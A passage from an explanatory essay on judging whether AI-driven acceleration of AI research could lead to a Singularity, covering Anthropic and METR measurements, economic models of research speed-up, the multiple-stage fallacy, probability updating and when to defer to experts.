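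The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) how Anthropic made the second estimate. The company drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated each category from 0 (no AI) to 5 (AI works entirely alone). "Leads" means level 4, where AI does most of the work from a general instruction and a person only supervises. No category reached level 5, but more than 90 percent of the work was at the level of collaboration or above.

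Neither figure measures speed. The share of code that Claude writes doesn't show how much useful code there is, or whether writing code was slowing the research. At Anthropic, the slow step has already moved from writing code to reviewing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people can't review code as fast as Claude now writes it.

The 26 percent figure is compatible with almost any speed of research. If Claude did that part of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If Claude took as long over it as people had, and those people found nothing else useful to do, research would go no faster. But Claude also helps with most of the remaining 74 percent, so the true speed-up could be well above 1.35. The levels are judgements by one Claude model about the work of others,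 and nobody has published a check by outside researchers.

Both figures do bear on claim 2, that AI does most of the research. AI writing 90 percent of the code is weak evidence even for this claim, since AI could do that long before it could choose what to investigate. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is better evidence, because such a rise would be surprising if AI were stuck at the level of an assistant. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than what Claude already does, but companies usually automate the easiest tasks first.

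### Why people misjudge their own speed

Asking researchers how much faster AI makes them is a simpler way to measure its effect, but their answers can be badly wrong. In a 2025 study, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who write software that anyone can use and change, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19 percent longer on tasks where AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Afterwards, they believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

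The trial's participants had just done the work themselves, yet they thought the tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down. Part of the slowdown came from inexperience with the tools, which dated from early 2025, so the trial doesn't show how much AI helps a researcher now. It is still a good reason to doubt people's impressions of how much AI helps them.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but had problems with the design. In February, METR (2026) reported that it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could say reliably how long a single task had taken. Developers had also become reluctant to work without AI, which makes a fair comparison harder to find as the tools improve. The raw results showed some signs of a speed-up, and METR thought it likely that AI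 now helped more than it had a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much.

Surveys are easier to run. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. This gap would be expected if people use AI partly for tasks that weren't worth doing by hand. Respondents also thought AI had already raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, around the time METR's trial measured a slowdown. The trial involved different people doing different work, but the contrast is some reason to doubt the survey's estimates.

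Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. Their median answer in March 2026 was a fourfold rise in output. By the autumn, according to Cotra, informal reports had reached about twelvefold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to the March figure, calls a true fourfold acceleration very unlikely and gives a guess of about 1.55-fold.

A company can also use a staff survey to argue that its AI cannot automate research, as Anthropic did in its risk report of February 2026. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not accept the survey as evidence for it, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, along with other evidence.

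High self-reports would be common whether AI doubled the speed of research or barely changed it, so a single survey has a likelihood ratio only a little above 1. Asking the same people the same question every quarter would be more informative, because constant exaggeration would cancel out and the trend might reflect a real change.

### From eight times the code to a small rise in progress

Counts of code avoid the problem of self-deception, but they don't directly measure research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as writing code and running the machines, from research, which includes deciding what to try. It also reports that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this increase might mean for research (Kwa, 2026). He stresses that others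 at METR disagree with his assumptions, but each step is easy to follow.

He starts with a standard formula from economics:

researcher's output = (amount of code)^β × (amount of other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of a researcher's time that went into coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be about half. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because each extra piece of code adds less when researchers don't have more ideas to test with it. The result hardly changed when Kwa varied how easily code can replace other work.

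Research needs computing power as well as people. Kwa uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the speed of research is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. With computing power fixed, 2.8 times the labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast.

Faster research speeds up AI progress as a whole by a smaller factor, because models improve through both better methods and larger training runs, and AI researchers speed up only the methods. If each had been supplying half of the progress, research that goes 1.77 times as fast would make overall progress (1.77 + 1) ÷ 2, or about 1.39, times as fast.

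The eightfold figure may be too high, because developers in METR's trial wrote very roughly 1.83 times as many lines for a similar job when they could use AI. Even after adjusting for that, some of the code may be worth little. Kwa mentions colleagues who view their experiments on web pages that AI built for them and that they would never have written by hand. The table shows all the steps under three assumptions.

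| | Every line counts | AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | Wordy, and half of the rest is useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful code | 8 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Researcher's output | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Speed of research | 1.77 | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| Total AI progress | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.12 |

An eightfold rise in code can therefore mean that AI progresses only 12 percent faster. Kwa thinks a gap this large is unlikely, and his central guess is that a researcher's output rises about 2.5-fold. A reader of Kwa's post gave an example from experience with new products, where AI made it easier to build and test ideas but good ones turned up about as often as before.

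The calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than code. If AI also made that work 1.3 times as productive, a researcher's output would rise 3.2-fold instead of 2.8-fold. The amount of code has also kept growing: in the filing that Infobae described, Anthropic said that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. If each line were still as useful, the same steps would give 6.7 times the output, research 2.8 times as fast, and total progress 1.9 times as fast. That matches METR's main estimate but only weakly confirms it, because the company may have counted engineers and contributors differently, and it seems unlikely that the average line is still as useful when code per person rises that fast.

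Cotra works in the opposite direction, using METR's estimate to infer how much researchers' labour must speed up. For total progress to double with no extra help from training compute, methods would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which she widens to two to three times because the estimate is uncertain. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the required speedup in labour at roughly tenfold today. She notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain that staff report.

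The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Kwa started from the same threshold of doubled progress but thought that about 3.5 times the labour would be enough, because he didn't separate better methods from larger training runs or allow for the easy ideas running out. Two careful people who have both worked at METR differ almost threefold on what a doubling requires, so nobody can yet infer the speed of research from the productivity of researchers. METR's approach of measuring the models themselves avoids most of the steps in that inference, which is a good reason to give it more weight than any count of code.

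### Looking for a singularity in economic data

Claim 5 concerns the whole economy, and economists can look for early signs of it in ordinary statistics. William Nordhaus did this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), first circulated in 2015. He asked whether computing could raise the growth rate of the rest of the economy to match its own, and concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

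Nordhaus's argument depends on how easily computing can replace other things. Suppose computing makes up 5 percent of spending and grows by 20 percent a year, while everything else grows by 2 percent. Total growth is then 2.9 percent. If computing gets cheaper and people buy so much more of it that its share of spending rises to half, total growth reaches 11 percent. But if they soon have enough computing and spend the money they save on housing and health care, computing's share shrinks and total growth falls back towards 2 percent, even if computers keep improving. Nordhaus found that consumers had behaved more like the second case.

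Production could still take off if machines replaced workers easily enough, since people can build machines much faster than they can raise and train workers. Then productivity should grow ever faster, capital's share of income should rise, and computers and software should make up a growing share of capital. Most of these tests were negative. Productivity growth, for example, had slowed. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in capital were both rising, but so slowly that Nordhaus put the point of takeoff about a century or more away.

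These results are evidence against the view that a take-off was already visible in the economy of the 2010s, but only weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, which would begin inside a few companies. If a laboratory doubled the speed of its research this year, productivity statistics would look no different. Someone who expected claim 5 to come true in the 2030s would have predicted Nordhaus's results almost as confidently as someone who expected it never to come true.

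The share of computers in capital is probably the first of his tests that AI will affect, because companies are buying so many chips. But an investment bubble would also raise that share. Productivity responds more slowly but is less likely to give a false positive.

Company revenue reacts faster than national statistics, but it can give a false impression of acceleration. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from faster-growing companies making up a larger share of the total. Suppose one company starts with $90 million in revenue and triples it every year, while another starts with $10 million and multiplies it by ten every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold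 in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, though neither company's growth has sped up. Anthropic's growth has since slowed, from about 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47 percent in the third, according to its November securities filing.

### Do people and organisations set the pace?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think that increasingly capable AI will take a long time to change the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the speed of its effects depends mostly on how fast people and organisations change, and they don't assume that automated research will lead to superintelligence.

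An AI system might read scans better than any doctor, for example, but a hospital would still have to win approval, rearrange its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and persuade patients. A smarter model wouldn't make these steps quicker. The argument applies mainly to claim 5, where it fits the history of earlier technologies well. It has less force inside an AI company, which can start using a new model the day it finishes training and has strong reasons to do so.

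Their other main point is that there is a "growing chasm" between what AI can do when someone can check the answer and what it can do on open-ended work. Developers train models largely by rewarding them for correct answers. This suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, but it is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

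In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continue to grow exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR had models design new ways of evaluating AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tests and said the result didn't surprise him.

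Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this is evidence against claim 2 coming true very soon. If AI were about to take over most research, one might expect it to produce at least a few usable designs. Producing none seems perhaps two or three times as likely if the takeover is further off. However, this is only one kind of task, and METR's own staff judged the designs.

The chasm may be narrower in AI research than elsewhere. Researchers can usually tell whether a new training method works by running it and checking a score, so a company can reward a model for finding methods that work, much as it rewards correct proofs. A model with mediocre judgement about which ideas to try could also make up for it by testing a thousand of them, if it had the computing power. It would still need to know which questions deserve a large experiment. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant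 contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Kapoor and his colleagues could be right about judgement and METR about speed if people keep supplying the judgement while AI does more and more of the other work.

### Telling a loop from a single jump

All these measurements cover at most one cycle of the feedback loop. The next step is to keep measuring, but the results will be easy to misread. According to dprkay, METR's trend is equivalent to about 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, which makes the old pace about 15 points a year.

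| Gain over the next year | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About 15 points | The speed-up was temporary, or the easy ideas have run out |
| About 29 points | AI's help is still growing, just fast enough to make up for harder ideas |
| Well over 29 points | AI's help is growing faster than the difficulty of research |

In the middle row, the loop can still be getting stronger even though the pace stays at twice the old one. Cotra points out that ideas keep getting harder to find and the company can't hire people any faster than before, so AI has to contribute more each month to hold the new pace. One more year may not be enough to tell the rows apart, since METR's interval for the last year ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models also get close to full marks on many of the tests, so the index needs harder ones.

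The timing of the acceleration could also help show its cause. If AI tools cause it, progress should speed up some months after Anthropic's staff get a better model, because researchers need time to use it and their ideas take time to reach the next training run. If bigger models cause it, scores should jump as soon as the bigger model exists and then rise at the old rate. METR has the dates on which each model became available inside the company, so it could test this without any new access.

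An experiment would provide better evidence still. METR's trial became hard to repeat because developers didn't want to work without AI, but a laboratory could compare two models instead. Each month it could draw lots to decide which research teams use the newest internal model and which use the one from six months before. It should measure progress more directly than by counting lines of code, for example by how much less computing power a training run needs to reach a fixed score. The difference between the teams would show how much one generation of AI adds to research. If the company repeated the experiment with the next generation and the difference grew, that would be direct evidence of a strengthening loop, and much harder to explain away than a bend in a graph. Teams share ideas, which would make the result less clear, and no company in a race wants to give half of its researchers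 an older model, though a tenth might be enough.

Other tests depend on what companies disclose. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping competitors, but most technical secrets lose their value as newer methods replace them, so the company could agree to release the material after a year. It says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Having two groups analyse the same data separately would guard against mistakes by either one, but not against gaps in what Anthropic showed them. During METR's visit, for example, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. The same measurement at OpenAI or Google would be closer to an independent experiment. It would also show whether either company has seen a similar acceleration, which cannot be determined from the 1.4-fold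 figure for all developers.

METR also saw Anthropic's internal forecasts of how a future model would perform. If laboratories gave such forecasts to an evaluator, who published them once the model was finished, outsiders could judge how well the laboratories understand their own pace. A laboratory that repeatedly predicted how much each generation would speed up the next would have a track record of forecasting the feedback loop, which nobody in this dispute has yet.

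## How should an assessor combine the evidence?

Nobody has a track record of forecasting the feedback loop, so an assessor has to build a probability from partial evidence about the five claims. A simple way is to estimate how likely each claim is if the earlier ones are true, and multiply the estimates. The answer will be rough, but the exercise shows which estimate deserves the most work.

### A worked example

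The assessor first chooses a deadline, say the end of 2045, and decides what would count as each claim coming true. The numbers in the table are invented and only illustrate the method.

| Claim | Best guess, if the earlier claims are true | Plausible range | Whole hypothesis across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People build human-level AI | 90% | 75–97% | 18–23% |
| 2. AI does most AI research | 85% | 65–95% | 17–24% |
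| 3. This speeds up progress | 90% | 75–97% | 18–23% |
| 4. The speed-up lasts until AI is far beyond humans | 35% | 10–70% | 6–43% |
| 5. The world changes radically | 90% | 70–98% | 17–24% |

The five best guesses multiply to about 22 percent. For the last column, the assessor moves each claim in turn from the bottom of its range to the top, leaving the other four at their best guesses. Claim 4 affects the total far more than the others do because the top of its range is seven times the bottom, while for the other claims it is at most one and a half times. If a month of reading about human-level AI led this assessor to raise claim 1 from 90 to 97 percent, the total would rise by less than two points.

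The total is about 3 percent if all five claims are at the bottom of their ranges and about 61 percent if all are at the top. Anyone who reports the 22 percent should report that spread too.

More than half of the remaining 78 percent goes to a future in which the first three claims come true and the fourth fails. In that future, AI reaches the human level, takes over most AI research and speeds it up, but then the gains run out. A person who gives the Singularity a 22 percent chance on these numbers therefore still expects very large changes in AI.

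### Too few steps and too many

People often forget that every step has to hold. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had been an outspoken student concerned about discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. According to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), 85 percent chose the second answer, but it can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. One explanation is that people average the probabilities of the parts when they should multiply them. The five best guesses in the table average 78 percent, so someone who made this mistake would find the hypothesis very likely. A detailed scenario such as "AI 2027" can mislead readers in a similar way, because each added detail makes the story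 easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written.

The opposite mistake is to make something look improbable by splitting it into many steps. Yudkowsky's *The multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from Nate Silver, a statistician known for election forecasts. In August 2015, Silver listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 percent chance, and arrived at about 2 percent. By the following March, Trump had done four of them. On Silver's numbers, Trump's chance should then have been 25 percent, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent, and he won the nomination.

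The number of steps can change the answer. Someone who gives each of the five claims 80 percent gets 33 percent for the whole. If they split each claim into two and still give each part 80 percent, they get 11 percent, though they have learned nothing new. To be consistent, they would have to give each part about 89 percent. Many people are reluctant to use such high numbers, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence.

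Yudkowsky thinks the most serious error is failing to imagine how much one would have learned if the earlier steps had come true. Suppose an assessor is evenly split on whether AI can supply good research ideas. If it can, each of the five claims is 90 percent likely, and if it can't, each is 30 percent likely. Each claim therefore has a 60 percent chance at first, and multiplying the five chances together gives about 8 percent. But if claim 1 comes true, AI probably can supply good ideas, so claim 2 rises to 75 percent. The next three rise in the same way to about 84, 88 and 89 percent. Multiplying these updated chances with the 60 percent for claim 1 gives the correct answer, about 30 percent, which is nearly four times as high.

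A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same result. AI that is excellent at programming but poor at much else might take over AI research and then produce human-level AI. An assessor who assumed that people would build human-level AI first would miss this route. In the worked example, claim 1 has a 10 percent chance of being false. If AI still took over the research in 30 percent of those cases, and the later claims were as likely as before, this route would add about one percentage point to the overall probability.

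### Some arguments really are long

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the step-by-step method to estimate the risk that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he multiplied six probabilities and got about 5 percent, though he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Nate Soares of MIRI suspected that the 5 percent figure was a product of the method. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he points out that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50 percent. Six steps then lead to about 1.5 percent and three steps to 12.5 percent, whatever the subject. Although Soares was on guard against this problem, his own estimate still depended somewhat on the number of steps. It was 77 percent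 with three steps and 69 percent with six.

Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need many things to go right. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities. He had also warned in his report that an argument with only one or two premises can hide how much it assumes. If several steps depend on a common cause, he suggests making that cause a separate step. In the example above, the assessor would first ask whether AI can supply good research ideas, and then estimate the probabilities of the five claims separately for each answer.

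Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that doctors will one day revive people frozen after death. Kaufman (2016) replies in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he used conditional probabilities all along and had hoped the answer would be high. He admits that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failure. But he defends the method in general, because companies routinely use it to estimate how many visitors to a website will become customers. It works better for them than guessing the total directly. It also makes people think about steps they would otherwise overlook, and overlooked steps are a common reason plans take longer than expected. He points out that Yudkowsky gave only two examples, too few to show that the method usually misleads.

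A more extreme case is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which multiplies ten conditional probabilities, ranging from 16 to 95 percent, and gets 0.4 percent. Five of them are the chances of avoiding delays from regulation, wars and other disruptions. Leaving these out would raise the result only to about 1 percent, so the low result comes mostly from the other five, which include a 16 percent chance that AI becomes cheap enough to run. A critic would do better to argue that some of those five should be higher than to object to the number of steps.

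Soares also suggests writing out the opposite conclusion as a series of steps. For the Singularity not to happen by 2045, three things might have to be true: better software alone can't sustain the speed-up, adding chips doesn't solve the problem, and nobody finds a much better method in the next 19 years. If the assessor gives each condition an 80 percent chance, the chance of no Singularity is 51 percent, well below the 78 percent implied by the table. Carlsmith would correctly object that these conditions aren't all necessary, because the hypothesis could fail in other ways, for example if governments stop the research. But the gap between the two answers is still a reason to look again at claim 4.

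Listing more routes to a conclusion can make it seem too likely, just as listing more steps can make it seem too unlikely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* discusses this reverse form of the multiple-stage fallacy. If someone lists five independent routes to an intelligence explosion and gives each a 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is 67 percent.

Five steps seem about right for the Singularity hypothesis, because informed people accept some of the claims and reject others. Another step is worth adding only if someone could reasonably accept all the earlier ones and still reject it. It also helps to write down a direct guess about the whole hypothesis before multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If the two numbers are far apart, at least one of them is wrong, and the assessor can look for the step that explains the gap.

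### Changing the estimate when news arrives

The assessor can update one claim at a time with a likelihood ratio. Suppose that a year from now an evaluator reports that Anthropic's progress is well above its present pace. The assessor thinks this result had a 50 percent chance if claim 4 is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false, so the ratio is 2.5. The odds on claim 4 rise from 35:65 to 87.5:65, which is a probability of about 57 percent. If the other four claims are unchanged, the probability of the whole hypothesis rises from 22 to about 36 percent.

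If the evaluator finds no such acceleration, the ratio is 50 to 80, or 0.625. Claim 4 then falls to about 25 percent and the whole hypothesis to about 16 percent. The assessor should work out both answers before the result comes in, when they have no unwelcome result to explain away. They can also calculate from these numbers that the evaluator has about a 30 percent chance of finding the acceleration.

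The same finding often reaches an assessor several times. The AI Futures Project might move its dates because of the evaluator's report, and a newspaper might then write about the new dates. If the assessor applied the ratio of 2.5 once for each of the three, the probability of claim 4 would rise to 89 percent instead of 57. To avoid this, they can list the original measurements and arguments they have used, and check what each new report is based on before changing a probability.

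An assessor can also count the same evidence twice by applying it to two claims. METR's finding at Anthropic makes claim 3 more likely, but it should barely change the estimate for claim 4, which already assumes that claim 3 is true.

### How much to rely on other people's judgement

The assessor still has to decide whether to take the probabilities from experts or work them out from the arguments. Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this question, in which two people disagree but are equally well informed and good at judging. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, describes two main answers. The equal weight view says both people should move halfway towards the other's opinion. Steadfast views allow at least one of them to sometimes keep their opinion.

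Gregory Lewis defends a strong form of the first answer in the forum essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*. In his example, Adam is 80 percent sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40 percent sure. An outsider who knew only that they were equally good at identifying trees would say 60 percent. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say the same, because holding an opinion doesn't make it more likely to be true. In his view, when other people know more than you do, you should move most of the way to their view, and if the experts disagree, you shouldn't be confident of any answer.

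Averaging people's estimates also reduces error. If ten people's errors are independent, their average is typically off by about a third as much as one person's estimate. Someone who trusts their own reading of the arguments over the average of a good group therefore needs a reason to think they are unusually reliable.

Critics say that splitting the difference makes people's beliefs turn with other people's opinions like a weather vane, as Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* puts it. It could also leave everyone unsure about nearly everything, since people disagree about so much. And if someone who believes in splitting the difference meets an equally good philosopher who doesn't, they should, by their own view, become less sure of it. Justin's *More Hope for Conciliationism* defends such views, but reports that another philosopher has written an "obituary" for them. An assessor has to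 judge the claim before philosophers settle this debate.

A more practical problem is that deference can distort the average it relies on. A reader of Lewis's essay added a third person, Charlie, who is also 40 percent sure that the tree is an oak. The average of the three opinions is 53 percent. But if Beatrice has already moved to 60 percent and announces that figure, Charlie will average 80, 60 and 40 and get 60 percent, because Adam's opinion is counted one and a half times.

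Another comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes a toy model in which people guess a quantity and can copy the group's average. Someone who only wants to be accurate does best by copying the average completely until the group is about 78 percent deferential, and by mixing in their own guess after that. The group would be more accurate if people contributed more independent guesses, but they copy too much because each of them gains by copying.

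An assessor can avoid much of this by keeping two estimates, one based on their own reading of the arguments and one that also takes account of what everyone else thinks. They should tell other people the first estimate, or both, but act on the second. *Evaluating expertise* recommends a similar procedure, in which the assessor forms their own impression, evaluates the experts one by one, combines the experts' opinions, and only then combines the result with their own impression. The order matters because it is hard to form an independent view after hearing what everyone else thinks.

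The arguments can also help the assessor choose whom to trust. If a doctor recommends a sleeping pill because its ingredients match the patient's star sign, the patient has reason to doubt the doctor's judgement as well as the recommendation. Similarly, someone who treats a rise in transistor counts as an equal rise in intelligence deserves less weight on claim 4, even if they have impressive credentials. But the assessor shouldn't mark experts down just for reaching a conclusion the assessor thinks is wrong, because that would leave only experts who agree with the assessor.

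### Which claims are safe to defer on?

How much an assessor should defer to experts depends on whether anyone has tested those experts on similar questions. The assessor should accept what specialists say about whether a computer has checked a proof, how fast chips have improved, or whether human research has needed increasing effort. For claim 1, the assessor can rely heavily on forecasts from people who have recently predicted AI progress well. Claims 2 and 3 increasingly depend on measurements, so the assessor can defer to evaluators about what they measured while still asking what the results imply.

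Whether to defer to economists on claim 5 is less straightforward. They know a lot about how slowly earlier technologies spread, and that would be a good reason to defer to them about AI of roughly human ability. But the estimate for claim 5 assumes that AI is already far beyond humans, and no economist has studied an economy like that.

The study of claim 4 resembles what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a cognitive island, a field in which it takes expertise to recognise an expert. Outsiders have no test of expertise they can use, and the field isn't linked to another that has one. People who start with poor judgement may then choose poor advisers, whose advice makes their judgement worse. The study of claim 4 isn't completely cut off, because the people who work on it also make predictions about efficiency, research inputs and the pace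 of progress that anyone can check later. Until more of those predictions can be checked, average expert opinion deserves less weight on claim 4 than on the other claims.

This doesn't mean the assessor's own opinion deserves much confidence. Suppose the assessor gives claim 4 a 20 percent chance based on the arguments, while the experts they respect average 50 percent. Giving the two equal weight produces the 35 percent in the worked example. On claim 1, the assessor might give the experts nine tenths of the weight. The range for claim 4 is wide, from 10 to 70 percent, because neither source has passed a test.

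### Acting without a consensus

Karnofsky largely sympathises with the many people who would rather wait until a mature field of experts agrees, but he gives three reasons not to wait. The first is that there may not be time. He compares AI to a slower version of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the evidence pointed to something big but institutions weren't used to dealing with it. In 2021 he put the chance of AI that transforms the world by 2036 at more than 10 percent, so waiting decades for a new field to form seemed reckless to him.

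His second reason is that taking an idea seriously helps people find what is wrong with it. When Karnofsky and his colleagues first asked AI researchers and economists about their arguments, the team couldn't state them precisely enough for anyone to refute. They wrote detailed reports partly to give critics something specific to criticize. His third reason is that anyone who always insists on a consensus will never be among the first to act on something important. He accepts some risk of fooling himself to get the most important cases right.

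A sceptic can answer that many false alarms would meet this standard. Intelligent people have often predicted disasters or transformations with detailed arguments that no expert had bothered to refute. The young Yudkowsky's fears about nanotechnology might have met the standard too. Publishing the arguments doesn't fully solve the problem, because people who find an idea silly seldom spend years looking for its flaws, while those who find it convincing may make a career of it.

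Both sides have a point, and the weight each deserves depends on the proposed action. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm if the Singularity came, but would otherwise be useless. It is worth paying for if the probability of the Singularity is above 10 percent. When the probability is near 10 percent, about nine in ten alarms will be false even if everyone's estimates are accurate, so a long list of false alarms doesn't prove that people were wrong to prepare. A second measure that prevents the same harm but costs $5 billion is worth paying for only if the probability is above 50 percent. Two people who put the probability at 15 and 45 percent should therefore agree to pay for the first measure and reject the second.

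The harm that would come from wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting the claim should affect what an assessor does, but not how probable they think the claim is. A family can insure its house against fire without believing that it will burn down. If someone raises their probability because the Singularity would be important, and then multiplies by its importance when deciding what to do, they count the stakes twice. Sceptics make the same kind of mistake if they lower their probability because they dislike the policies that believers propose.

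Waiting for information is useful only if the information could change the decision. In the worked example, the evaluator's report next year would move the probability from 22 percent to either 36 or 16. Both are above the 10 percent break-even point for the $1 billion measure, so there is no reason to delay it. But a third measure that cost $3 billion and prevented the same $10 billion of harm would be worth buying at 36 percent and not at 22, so it would make sense to wait for the report.

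This assumes that the measure will still work in a year. If AI is improving quickly by then, it may be too late to train inspectors or negotiate an agreement, so it could be worth paying now to keep the option open. At 36 percent, the third measure would prevent an expected $3.6 billion of harm, $0.6 billion more than it costs. The assessor gives that result about a 30 percent chance, so they should be willing to spend up to roughly $180 million on preparations today, even though they think the measure isn't yet worth buying.
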